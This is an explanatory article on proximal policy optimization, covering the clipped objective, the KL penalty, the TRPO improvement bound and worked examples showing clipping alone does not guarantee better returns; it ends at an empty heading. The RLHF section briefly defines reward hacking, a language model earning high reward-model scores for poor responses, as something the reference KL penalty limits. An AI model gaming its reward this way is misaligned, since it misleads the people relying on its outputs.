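# Dropping the KL Penalty from PPO: Why Clipping Often Suffices and Which Guarantees Are Lost

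## The clipped objective and the KL penalty in PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) as an alternative to trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an earlier method with a more complicated update. Engineers have since used PPO to train simulated robots, game-playing programs and language models.

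PPO repeatedly collects a batch of experience, adjusts the program's behaviour many times on that batch, and then discards it. The adjustments have to stay modest because a batch becomes a poor guide once the behaviour has drifted far from what produced it. To limit them, Schulman and colleagues proposed clipping the gain that any single action can contribute, or penalizing KL divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. The two methods can be combined, but most implementations use only clipping.

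### Policies, returns and advantages

At each step the learning program, or agent, observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of picking action a in state s. In PPO a neural network computes these probabilities, and training changes the network's parameters, θ.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, such as one game. If a task has no natural end, each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ is just below 1. The aim of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

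To tell good actions from bad ones, PPO needs a baseline. Ivanov (2019), in *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, sets out the usual one. The value V(s) is the average return that a policy collects from state s onward. Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If a policy averages 10 points from some state, and 12 when it starts by going left, then going left has an advantage of +2. The advantages in any state average to zero over the policy's own choices. In practice nobody knows V or Q exactly, so a second network estimates V, and PPO uses noisy estimates of the advantages.

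### Why reusing a batch calls for a limit

The plain policy-gradient method makes advantageous actions more probable and disadvantageous ones less probable. It takes one gradient step on each batch of data and then needs a new batch, which is wasteful when data is hard to collect. PPO takes many steps on the same batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a documentation page from OpenAI's teaching library Spinning Up, lists defaults of 4,000 environment steps per batch and up to 80 gradient steps on each batch.

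After the first of those steps, the policy in training is no longer the policy that collected the data. Call the collector the old policy. The probability ratio records how far the two have separated on a sampled action:

r = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

The ratio is 1 for every sample when the round begins. Weighting each advantage by its ratio gives the unclipped surrogate, a stand-in for the true gain in return:

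L^CPI = E[ r · A ]

Here E is the average over the batch, and CPI stands for conservative policy iteration, the 2002 method that the formula comes from. An action that the new policy picks twice as often as the old policy counts double, so the weighting corrects for the change in action choices.

L^CPI does not correct for changes in which states the policy visits. A policy that acts differently reaches different states, but the batch contains only those the old policy reached. Ivanov shows that a full correction would also need the ratio of how often each policy visits each state. The algorithm has no access to this ratio, and L^CPI in effect sets it to 1, which is tolerable while the two policies are close. Errors in the advantages add to the problem. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a large update can raise the probability of actions that looked good only because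 of noise or one lucky trajectory.

L^CPI does not keep the new policy close to the old one. When the advantage is positive, the surrogate keeps rising as the ratio rises, and when it is negative, the surrogate keeps rising as the ratio falls toward zero. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated steps on the plain policy-gradient objective often led to destructively large updates. On one simulated robot, training on L^CPI without clipping or a penalty produced a policy that did worse than random behaviour.

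TRPO deals with this by maximising L^CPI only over a trust region, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the old policy stays below a threshold δ. Solving this constrained problem takes approximate second-order calculations, which are awkward for large networks. PPO instead changes the objective so that ordinary gradient ascent is enough.

### The clipped objective, case by case

The clipped objective is

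L^CLIP = E[ min( r · A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A ) ]

The clip function leaves r unchanged between 1−ε and 1+ε and otherwise replaces it with the nearer bound. A common choice for ε is 0.2. Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, proves that each term equals min(r · A, A + ε|A|). This form is perhaps easier to read, since it shows that each sample's contribution is capped slightly above its starting value.

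With ε = 0.2, a ratio of 1.3 or 0.7 lies outside the range. Four cases follow, depending on the sign of the advantage.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Zero |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Pushes the ratio up |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Pushes the ratio down |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Zero |

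In the top row, a good action has already become 30% more probable. The minimum selects the clipped term, which stays at 1.2 however much further the ratio rises, so its gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero in the bottom row, where a bad action has already become 30% less probable. In the two middle rows, the policy has moved the wrong way, and the sample keeps its full gradient. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) states this as a single condition, that a sample contributes to the gradient if its ratio is inside the clipping range or if r − 1 and the advantage have opposite signs.

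The middle rows show why the formula takes a minimum. If the objective used only the clipped term, that term would be a constant 0.8 in the second row, and the sample would supply no gradient for restoring a good action that an earlier step had made rarer. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) notes that without the minimum, the gradient would vanish even where the objective is worse than at the start.

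The minimum also guarantees that L^CLIP never exceeds L^CPI. Schulman and colleagues therefore call L^CLIP a pessimistic bound, meaning a bound on the surrogate, not on the policy's true performance.

With zero gradient, the sample at 1.3 stops raising its own ratio but does not bring it back to 1.2. Because all samples share one network, the gradients of other samples can still raise that ratio to 1.5 or beyond. *OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) accordingly states that the clip does not place a hard bound on the optimiser's step, the KL divergence or cumulative drift.

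### KL divergence and total variation distance

Two measures of drift recur in the theory of PPO. Suppose a state has two actions, left and right. The old policy picks each with probability 0.5. The new policy picks left with probability 0.65 and right with 0.35, so the probability ratios are 1.3 and 0.7.

The KL divergence from the old policy to the new one averages the logarithm of old probability over new, using the old policy's probabilities as weights:

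KL(π_old ‖ π_new) = 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.65) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.35) ≈ −0.131 + 0.178 = 0.047

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of the policies. The reverse divergence, KL(π_new ‖ π_old), is 0.046 here, which is very close to KL(π_old ‖ π_new), but the difference can be very large in other cases.

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

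TV = ½ · ( |0.65 − 0.5| + |0.35 − 0.5| ) = 0.15

The total variation distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn one policy into the other, here 15 percentage points from right to left, so it can never exceed 1. KL divergence has no upper limit and grows more than proportionally as the total variation distance increases. If the new policy picked left with probability 0.95, the total variation distance would triple to 0.45, while the KL divergence would rise about eighteenfold, to 0.83. If the new policy never went right, the KL divergence from the old policy would be infinite.

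### The penalised objective and the combined form

The second of PPO's two devices subtracts the divergence from the unclipped surrogate:

L^KLPEN = E[ r · A − β · KL(π_old ‖ π_new) ]

The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the old policy. The penalty has a theoretical basis. With a suitable coefficient, and with the largest divergence over all states in place of the average, such an objective is a lower bound on the new policy's performance. The penalty also compares the whole action distribution in each visited state, including actions that the batch never sampled, whereas the clip uses only the probability ratio for the action that the old policy took.

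Choosing β is the difficulty. Schulman and colleagues found it hard to pick one value that suits different problems, or even a single problem from start to finish. Their remedy adjusts β after every round. The user sets a target divergence, and the algorithm measures the average divergence d that the round has produced:

- if d is below the target divided by 1.5, halve β;
- if d is above the target times 1.5, double β.

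Otherwise β stays the same. With a target of 0.01, the thresholds are about 0.0067 and 0.015, so a round that ended with a KL divergence of 0.047, as in the two-action example, would double β for the next round. The rule does not correct the round that has already overshot. The constants 1.5 and 2 are rules of thumb, and the algorithm is not very sensitive to them, according to the same source. The starting value of β matters little because the rule soon corrects it.

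Schulman and colleagues mention that the penalty can accompany the clip as well as replace it. The combined objective is then

L^CLIP − β · E[ KL(π_old ‖ π_new) ]

Liu calls this combination the full PPO objective, though he writes the divergence in the reverse order. Dropping the penalty means setting β to zero, which leaves L^CLIP. Ivanov credits the PPO paper with the finding that this makes no difference to empirical performance. However, the paper's published comparison included clipping and the penalty only as alternatives, with no entry for the two together.

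The two-action state shows what the penalty adds. Let left have an advantage of +1 and right −1, and let p be the new probability of going left. The unclipped surrogate is then 2p − 1, which is highest at p = 1, so maximizing it on one batch would change the policy from an even choice to always going left. The other objectives behave as follows.

| Objective | Where it is highest |
|---|---|
| Clip alone, ε = 0.2 | Any p from 0.6 to 1 |
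| KL penalty alone, β = 1 | p ≈ 0.81 |
| Clip and penalty, β = 1 | p = 0.6 |
| Clip and penalty, β = 10 | p ≈ 0.55 |

The clipped objective rises until p = 0.6, where the ratios reach 1.2 and 0.8, and is flat beyond that, so a policy that has overshot to 0.9 scores the same as one that stopped at 0.6. Adding a KL penalty with β = 1 leaves the maximum at 0.6 but makes the objective decrease beyond it, which pushes an overshot policy back. The penalty stops the policy before the clip does only when β exceeds 4.8. At moderate β, the penalty therefore matters in this small example only after an overshoot.

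In *KLip-PPO*, Colletti and Holzinger (2026) prove the related result that the gradient of L^CLIP is identical to that of a KL-penalised surrogate in which every sample has its own coefficient. That coefficient is zero for most samples, and in the two zero-gradient cases it is exactly the size needed to cancel the sample's policy-gradient term. This penalty only cancels that term, whereas an ordinary penalty with a fixed β would pull the policy back.

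The first full-batch gradient of each round is the same for L^CPI, L^CLIP, the penalised objective and the combined form. All ratios are 1 at that point, so the clip is inactive, and the KL divergence is at its minimum, where its gradient is zero. An implementation that took only one gradient step per batch could therefore drop the penalty without changing the update. The gradients can differ only when the batch is reused, and they can differ more as the number of steps grows.

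### Two penalties with the same name

Language-model training also uses a KL penalty, though usually a different one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy is the language model, each action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a reward model trained on human preferences scores the finished response. Trainers commonly penalize the model for diverging from a reference policy, which is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began.

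*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu et al., 2026) distinguishes staying near the old policy, which keeps the updates stable, from staying near the reference policy, which preserves what the model already knew and counters reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model earns high scores from the reward model for poor responses.

| | Old-policy KL penalty | Reference KL penalty |
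|---|---|---|
| What it compares | The new policy with the policy that collected the current batch | The policy in training with a fixed earlier model |
| What it is for | Keeping each update within reach of its data | Limiting reward hacking and preserving prior knowledge |
| Where it enters | The objective of the policy update, with the clip or in its place | The reward for each token, or the loss directly |

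The place of entry has consequences. In the reward version that Rane and colleagues describe, each token's reward is reduced by

β · ( log π_old(token) − log π_ref(token) )

and the reward model's score arrives at the last token. Both probabilities are fixed once the batch exists. The term therefore shapes the advantages, but it exerts no separate pull while the gradient steps are under way.

The two penalties also differ in that only the one against the reference policy reflects how far the model has moved in total. The reference policy is fixed, but the old policy changes with every batch, so the penalty against the old policy starts again from zero each round. A hundred small updates can therefore move the model a long way without that penalty ever becoming large.

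The two KL penalties are easy to confuse because both coefficients are usually written β, and Liu even writes π_ref for the old policy. When a language-model paper describes PPO with a KL penalty, it generally means the clip plus the reference penalty, with the old-policy penalty already dropped. He and colleagues present the standard method this way.

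## What the KL penalty guarantees in theory

The penalty toward the old policy is based on a theorem that gives a lower bound on the expected return after a single update. An algorithm that maximises this bound in every round never makes the policy worse, a property called monotonic improvement. PPO's penalty resembles the one in the theorem, but its coefficient is far smaller than the theorem requires, and several of the theorem's other conditions also fail in practice.

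### An exact formula for the change in return

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π, with rewards discounted by γ. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that any two policies satisfy

J(π_new) − J(π_old) = E_new[ A(s₀, a₀) + γ · A(s₁, a₁) + γ² · A(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The advantages A are those of the old policy, but E_new averages over episodes from the new policy. This equation, the performance difference identity, is exact however far apart the two policies are.

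The proof uses the fact that A(s, a) is the expected value of r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and V is the old policy's value function. When we sum these terms along an episode, weighting step t by γ^t, the value of every state after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. This leaves the discounted rewards minus V(s₀). Averaged over the new policy's episodes, the discounted rewards are J(π_new), and V(s₀) is J(π_old) because both policies start from the same distribution of states.

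Grouping the sum by state gives a second form:

J(π_new) − J(π_old) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ A(s, a) ], with s from d_new and a from π_new

Here d_new is the share of time the new policy spends in each state, with step t weighted by γ^t. The factor 1/(1−γ) is the sum of these weights, which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

If the new policy's actions have a non-negative average advantage in every state, the return cannot fall, whichever states the policy visits. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) point out in the TRPO paper, *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, that estimation errors will typically make the average negative in some states. Whether the return rises then depends on how often the new policy visits those states.

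### How the surrogate goes wrong

The surrogate replaces the unknown d_new with d_old, the old policy's state distribution:

J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≈ L^CPI / (1−γ)

A small task shows the error this substitution can introduce. An agent starts in room 1, where going right leads to room 2. Going right in room 2 earns 1 point, and going left in either room ends the episode with no points. The old policy goes right with probability 0.5 in each room, so its expected undiscounted return is 0.25. The advantage of going right is 0.25 in room 1 and 0.5 in room 2, and the advantage of going left is -0.25 in room 1 and -0.5 in room 2. The surrogate always weights room 2 by 0.5, the old policy's probability of reaching it.

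| New chance of right, room 1 | New chance of right, room 2 | Predicted change | True change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | +0.20 | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

When the policy changes only in room 1, the prediction is exact. When it changes in both rooms, the prediction has an error, and doubling both changes quadruples that error. In the last row, the surrogate predicts no change, but the return falls from 0.25 to 0.21 because the new policy enters room 2 more often and acts worse there.

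The surrogate and the true return have the same value and gradient at the old policy, so a small enough step that raises one also raises the other. As Schulman, Levine and colleagues note, this does not establish how large the step can be. Determining that requires a bound on the surrogate's error.

### From the error to a KL penalty

Kakade and Langford found such a limit for conservative policy iteration, which follows the old policy with probability 1−α and a greedier policy with probability α. They proved how much improvement each α guarantees and which α guarantees the most. Suppose γ is 0.99, the largest reward is 1, and the greedier policy has an average advantage of 0.1 (in their units, which scale values by 1−γ). The recommended α is then 0.00025, so the new policy would follow the greedier one at one step in 4,000. They also state, without giving the example, that a two-state task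 meets their bound exactly, so no better limit holds for every task.

Neural-network policies are not mixtures of this kind. Schulman, Levine and colleagues extended the result to any pair of policies by letting α be the largest total variation distance between them in any state. In their main proof, the two policies choose actions using shared random numbers, arranged so that both pick the same action with probability at least 1−α in every state.

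1. In any state, the new policy's average advantage is at most 2α · max|A| in size. The old policy's average advantage is zero, so only the draws on which the policies disagree contribute. Those draws have a probability of at most α, and each changes the advantage by at most 2 · max|A|.
2. Until their first disagreement, both policies pass through the same states. The chance that they have disagreed before step t is at most 1 − (1−α)^t.
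3. After a disagreement they may be in different states, where the new policy's average advantages differ by at most 4α · max|A|.
4. The surrogate's error at step t is therefore at most 4α · max|A| · (1 − (1−α)^t). Summing over all steps with their discount weights, and rounding up, gives 4γ · max|A| · α² / (1−γ)².

The distance α is squared in the bound because, as the two rooms illustrate, the policies have to disagree once to reach different states and again later for that difference to matter. The factor 1/(1−γ) is also squared, because errors add up over many steps and the policies have had many earlier chances to separate. With α = 0.1, the chance that they have separated within ten steps can be as high as 65%.

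The square of the total variation distance never exceeds the KL divergence, so the largest KL divergence over states can replace α². The result is the TRPO bound:

J(π_new) ≥ J(π_old) + L^CPI / (1−γ) − C · max KL(π_old ‖ π_new), with C = 4γ · max|A| / (1−γ)²

*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the KL divergence in either direction bounds the total variation distance between the two policies, because that distance is symmetric.

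### Why maximising the bound cannot lower the return

Call the right-hand side of the TRPO bound B(π_new). At the old policy itself, the surrogate is zero because the advantages average to zero, and the KL divergence is zero as well. B(π_old) is therefore exactly J(π_old). If π_new maximises B, then

J(π_new) ≥ B(π_new) ≥ B(π_old) = J(π_old)

The left inequality is the bound. The middle one holds because the old policy was a candidate in the maximization, so the maximum is at least as large as the old policy's value. The same argument applies in every round, so the returns never fall from one policy to the next. Statisticians use the same method in minorization-maximization algorithms, which include expectation maximization.

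The argument holds for any new policy with B(π_new) ≥ B(π_old), even if that policy does not maximize B. A small enough step in the right direction always raises B, unless the surrogate's gradient is already zero. This is because, near the old policy, the surrogate grows in proportion to the size of the step, while the KL divergence grows with its square.

This chain of inequalities requires the penalty. Without it, the right-hand side would be J(π_old) + L^CPI/(1−γ), which can exceed the true return, as the last row of the table shows.

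### How large the coefficient has to be

C applies to the total return, whereas PPO's surrogate is an average per time step. Multiplying the bound by 1−γ puts both in the same units and gives the coefficient that PPO's β would have to match:

β = 4γ · max|A| / (1−γ)

With γ = 0.99 and max|A| = 1, C is 39,600 and β is 396. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues tried fixed β values of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, which are between about 40 and 1,320 times too small. The required β scales with the advantages, so doubling all rewards doubles it. But if a program rescales its advantages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, max|A| is at least 1, so the required β is at least 396.

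At the step sizes that PPO takes, a coefficient of 396 makes the penalty much larger than any possible gain in the surrogate. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the PPO paper reports a KL divergence of about 0.02 after the first update with the clipped objective. That figure is an average over states, so the maximum in the theorem is at least as large, and the penalty is at least 396 × 0.02 ≈ 7.9. If all ratios stay between 0.8 and 1.2, the surrogate cannot exceed 0.2. At best, then, the bound guarantees that the return per step will not fall by more than about 7.7, even though no policy could lose more than 1 per step.

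The bound can show improvement only when the update is small enough. The surrogate gain is at most twice the total variation distance times max|A|, and by Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). With max|A| = 1, the gain is at most √(2 · KL), so the penalty outweighs it whenever the KL divergence exceeds 2/β².

| γ | Steps that matter, 1/(1−γ) | Required β | Largest KL at which the bound can show a gain |
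|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 36 | 0.0015 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 396 | 0.000013 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 3,996 | 0.00000013 |

At γ = 0.99, the adaptive penalty's target of 0.01 is nearly 800 times the largest divergence the theorem can support. The gap is much smaller for tasks with short horizons, because the policies have little time to reach different states.

In the two-action state used earlier to compare the objectives, a penalty with β = 1 let the probability of left rise from 0.5 to 0.81 in one round. With β = 396, it rises only to 0.5013. If the coefficient and the 2-point gap between the actions stayed the same, the policy would need about 435 rounds to choose left 90% of the time. A policy that moved each round to the point where the clipped objective stops rising would pass 90% in the fourth round.

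Schulman, Levine and colleagues wrote that the theoretical coefficient would make the steps very small, so they replaced the penalty with TRPO's trust region.

### Sharper bounds

Later work removed some of the slack. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* derived a bound that penalises the average divergence over states instead of the maximum, and offered it as a new foundation for TRPO. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a bound of this kind:

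J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ 1/(1−γ) · ( L^CPI − 2γm/(1−γ) · average TV )

The average is over the states that the old policy visits. The number m is the new policy's average advantage in the state where that average is largest in absolute value. *ExO-PPO* (Wang and Yang, 2026) still starts from this version to extend PPO to data from several earlier policies.

This result brings theory closer to what programs can measure, but it does not justify PPO's penalty. Converted to KL divergence, the bound from Achiam and colleagues penalises the square root of the average KL divergence, whereas PPO penalises the average itself. For small steps, the square root is much larger than the average. The bound also still depends on the worst state, since m is a maximum over all states and depends on the new policy.

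Replacing m with the constant max|A| avoids having to compute m. The bound remains valid but becomes useless for long horizons. With γ = 0.99 and max|A| = 1, the penalty is 198 times the average total variation distance, while the gain is at most twice that distance. The old policy therefore maximizes this objective, and the update avoids lowering the return only by leaving the policy unchanged.

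Achiam and colleagues also calculated how much damage a TRPO step can do when the average KL divergence stays below δ. The return can fall by at most

√(2δ) · γm / (1−γ)²

TRPO's experiments used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which make this limit about 1,400m. The performance difference identity alone limits the loss to m/(1−γ), or 100m, so the new limit adds nothing at these settings. With the same γ, it becomes informative only when δ is below about 0.00005.

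Pinsker's inequality, which Achiam and colleagues use, would also tighten the TRPO bound. Schulman, Levine and colleagues used TV² ≤ KL, but Pinsker's inequality gives TV² ≤ KL/2, so C can be half as large. The required β at γ = 0.99 then drops from 396 to 198, still about 20 times the largest fixed value in the PPO paper. Achiam and colleagues call such penalties "quite steep" when γ is close to 1, and they too use a trust region in their practical algorithm to allow larger steps.

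The horizon matters so much because the bound accounts for changes in the states that the policy visits. Jia and colleagues apply the bound to language models by treating the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. The model does not influence which prompts it receives, so with exact advantages and unlimited data, the surrogate equals the true change in reward and the guarantee requires no penalty. Any need for a limit then comes from noise in a finite batch. If each token is an action instead, the states are partial responses, which depend on the policy, and the surrogate can err as in the two-room example.

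### What practice gives up even with the penalty

A small coefficient alone would break the guarantee, but PPO with a KL penalty also departs from the theorem in other ways.

**The average replaces the maximum.** The theorem penalises the largest KL divergence in any state, including states that the old policy never visited. A program can only average over the states in its batch, and an average can hide large changes. For example, if 40 states in a batch of 4,000 have a KL divergence of 1 and the rest have none, the average is only 0.01. A divergence of 1 is enough to change the probabilities of two actions from 50% each to about 96% and 4%.

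Schulman, Levine and colleagues used cart-pole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, to test whether the substitution matters. It was their only task where they could compute the maximum. Limiting the maximum made learning somewhat slower, but the two limits otherwise had a similar effect. This is reassuring but limited evidence, since the cart-pole policy had only six parameters.

The user or a rule of thumb sets β. Ivanov observes that the constant C is hard to estimate and that in PPO it becomes a setting to tune. C depends on the largest advantage over all states and actions, which is unknown, and the largest one in a batch may underestimate it. The adaptive rule adjusts β to reach a target divergence rather than to match C, so it would quickly move β away from a value that satisfied the theorem. In the two-action state, with a target of 0.01 and a starting value of 396, the rule would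 halve β six times in a row, to about 6.

The TRPO bound assumes exact advantages, but PPO uses estimates. If the estimates are off by up to e, the surrogate's predicted gain can be off by up to 2e times the total variation distance. With a distance of 0.1 and errors of up to 0.5, the predicted gain can be off by up to 0.1, which is half the largest gain possible when max|A| = 1.

A guarantee is possible even with estimation error. Kakade and Langford's algorithm collects enough samples to estimate the greedier policy's average advantage to a chosen accuracy and stops when the estimate is too small to trust, so every update improves the policy with high probability. PPO has no such test and updates the policy after every batch, even when the evidence of improvement is weak.

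The sampled states have the wrong weights. The theorem weights a state reached at step t by γ^t, but Ivanov notes that implementations of policy-gradient methods usually omit this factor. With γ = 0.99, a state at step 500 should count less than 1% as much as the starting state, but without the factor both count the same. There is also sampling error, since a batch contains only some of the states that the old policy could have reached.

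**PPO does not check its final policy against the bound.** The monotonic improvement argument needs that policy to score at least as well as the old one on the bound, but PPO computes each gradient step on a small random part of the batch and accepts the resulting policy. TRPO shortens its step until the surrogate improves and the average KL divergence is within the limit. Schulman, Levine and colleagues report that without this search, TRPO occasionally took steps that caused a catastrophic loss of performance.

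A KL penalty may not even keep the KL divergence near its target. Xie (2024), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, trained several versions of PPO on Atari games, with a KL threshold of 0.02 for the penalised version. KL divergence was consistently high both in that version and in the one with clipping alone. A version that stopped each round early once the divergence reached the threshold kept it low.

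A practical penalty can still be useful despite these departures. TRPO makes several of the same approximations, and Schulman, Levine and colleagues still found that it tended to improve steadily. The bound covers the worst possible task, and most tasks are probably much less difficult. But the success of such methods is an experimental finding, which the theorem does not explain at the step sizes they use.

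Ivanov writes that PPO without the KL term is no longer a lower bound in general and loses the intuition of guaranteed improvement. The penalised objective that engineers ran was not a lower bound either, because it had the theorem's form but did not meet its conditions. Engineers who drop the penalty therefore lose a term that pulls the policy back toward the old one, but they do not lose a working guarantee.

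## Why the clipped objective alone is not a lower bound on performance

L^CLIP is a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate L^CPI, but not on the new policy's return. Writers on PPO often call it just "a lower bound", but only a lower bound on the return could guarantee that an update doesn't make the policy worse.

### Two meanings of "lower bound"

The two claims are easy to tell apart as formulas:

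1. L^CLIP ≤ L^CPI
2. J(π_old) + L^CLIP / (1−γ) ≤ J(π_new)

The first always holds because of the minimum in L^CLIP. The second would give monotonic improvement, and it is false in general.

In the introduction to the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues describe the clipped objective as a lower bound on "the performance of the policy". When they derive the objective, however, they argue only that it is a lower bound on the unclipped one, and their plot for the Hopper robot compares surrogates with each other. They do mention a real bound on performance in the background section, but it is TRPO's and contains the largest KL divergence over states, which L^CLIP lacks.

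Later works differ in how precisely they say what the clipped objective bounds. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) makes the first claim, that clipping gives a pessimistic estimate of the original surrogate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the clipped objective a "conservative lower-bound surrogate" without saying what it bounds. *PPO in the Fisher–Rao geometry* (Lascu, Šiška and Szpruch, 2025) rejects the second claim, stating that the clipped surrogate is not a lower bound on the change in return and so does not generally guarantee improvement.

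The confusion may come from the order in which the terms enter. Ivanov starts from the TRPO bound, which already has a KL penalty, and then adds the clip:

L^CLIP / (1−γ) − C · max KL ≤ L^CPI / (1−γ) − C · max KL ≤ J(π_new) − J(π_old)

Taking the minimum here lowers a quantity that was already below the true change, so the result is still a lower bound. Without the KL terms, the left inequality still holds but the right one fails, which is why Ivanov writes that the bound is lost when the penalty is removed.

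Clipping cannot make up for the missing penalty, because L^CLIP equals L^CPI whenever all the ratios lie between 1−ε and 1+ε. If L^CPI overestimates the gain from an update in that range, L^CLIP overestimates it by the same amount.

### An update that lowers the return

In the two-room task, the surrogate did not reflect a fall in return, but maximising the surrogate did not favour the update that caused it. In the next task, the update that maximises L^CLIP lowers the return.

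An episode begins in state 1. Action a leads to state 2, and action b ends the episode with a reward of −0.1. In state 2, action c ends the episode with 0 and action d ends it with 2. The policy has a single parameter q, which is the probability of both a and c. A neural network could behave this way if the two states looked alike to it. There is no discounting, so the expected return is

J(q) = 2q(1−q) − 0.1(1−q)

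The old policy has q = 0.5 and a return of 0.45. Under that policy, state 2 is worth 1 on average, which gives these advantages:

| State | Action | Result | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | Move to state 2 | +0.55 |
| 1 | b | End with −0.1 | −0.55 |
| 2 | c | End with 0 | −1 |
| 2 | d | End with 2 | +1 |

Raising q therefore improves the choice in state 1 and worsens the choice in state 2. To weigh the two effects, the surrogate uses the old policy's visits, which are 1 per episode for state 1 and 0.5 for state 2:

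- State 1 contributes 0.55q − 0.55(1−q) = 1.1(q − 0.5).
- State 2 contributes 0.5 · ( −q + (1−q) ) = −(q − 0.5).

The sum is 0.1(q − 0.5), so the surrogate favours a higher q. (PPO averages over steps instead of summing over an episode. That divides everything by 1.5, the expected number of steps, and leaves the maximum where it is.)

With ε = 0.2, the clip has no effect until q reaches 0.6, where the ratios are 1.2 for a and c and 0.8 for b and d. Beyond that point, it caps the gain in state 1 at 0.11, but the loss in state 2 keeps growing because the clip does not limit changes that make the objective worse. L^CLIP is then 0.61 − q, so its maximum is at q = 0.6, where the predicted gain is 0.01.

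| q | L^CLIP per episode | True change in return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.525 | +0.0025 | +0.00125 |
| 0.55 | +0.005 | 0 |
| 0.6 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.65 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

The return falls from 0.45 to 0.44 at q = 0.6. This drop must come from the objective itself, because the advantages were exact, the data unlimited and the maximisation perfect, and no ratio left the clip range. The last row shows that L^CLIP can also be below the true change, but only once q is past the point where the optimiser stops.

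Any q between 0.5 and 0.55 raises the return, so a small step would have been safe. An optimiser that took only a few gradient steps might stop within that range. But L^CLIP rises at the same rate on both sides of 0.55, so nothing in the objective marks that value as a limit.

The next batch reverses the drop in return, but the one after it lowers the return again. If each round fully maximizes L^CLIP, q moves from 0.5 to 0.6, then back to 0.52, then up to 0.616, with returns of 0.450, 0.440, 0.451 and 0.435. The policy stays near the best value of q, which is 0.525, but the return does not improve steadily.

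### Why the surrogate misses the loss

When q rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the better choice in state 1 adds 0.11 to the average return per episode. The worse choice in state 2 reduces the return by 0.2 per visit. The old policy visits state 2 in half of all episodes, so the surrogate subtracts 0.10. The new policy visits it in 60% of episodes, so the actual reduction is 0.12.

| | Gain in state 1 | Cost in state 2 | Total |
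|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, old visits | 0.11 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | +0.01 |
| True change, new visits | 0.11 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | −0.01 |

The new policy enters state 2 more often and behaves worse there, and the surrogate leaves out the product of these two changes. For any q, that product is (q − 0.5) extra visits times a loss of 2(q − 0.5) per visit, so the surrogate overestimates the change in performance by exactly 2(q − 0.5)².

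The probability ratio cannot correct this because it adjusts only for the choice of action in each visited state, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes. The clip acts on the same ratio, so it limits the change in each action's probability but does not account for the states those actions lead to.

The error also shows up in the gradient. At q = 0.5 the surrogate and the true return both have a slope of 0.1, so a small first step raises the true return. The surrogate's slope stays at 0.1 up to q = 0.6, but the true slope falls to zero at 0.525 and reaches −0.3 at 0.6, so further steps on the same batch past 0.525 lower the true return. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) treats this gap as a bias in PPO's gradient and bounds its size.

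In longer episodes, small changes in action probabilities can add up to a large change in how often the policy visits a state. If a state lies ten steps from the start and each of those steps has a ratio of 1.2, the new policy reaches it by that route about six times as often as the old one, even though every ratio is inside the clip range. In language models, where the state is the text so far, the routes are much longer. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO, a relative of PPO common in language-model training, uses only the current token's ratio and ignores those of earlier tokens. If 200 preceding tokens each have a ratio of 1.01, the new model is about 7.3 times as likely to produce that text.

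#### A smaller clip range

In the two-state task, the maximum of L^CLIP is at q = 0.5(1 + ε), so the return rises if ε is below 0.1. That limit depends on the rewards. If b lowers the reward by 0.01 instead of 0.1, the surrogate's slope drops to 0.01, and ε has to be below 0.01 for the return to rise. For any fixed ε, there is a version of the task in which the update lowers the return.

L^CLIP rises linearly up to the edge of the clipping range, so its maximum is at the edge however small the predicted gain. The error in that prediction depends only on how far the policy moves, so an update with a small predicted gain can do as much harm as one with a large predicted gain.

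#### The role of the shared parameter

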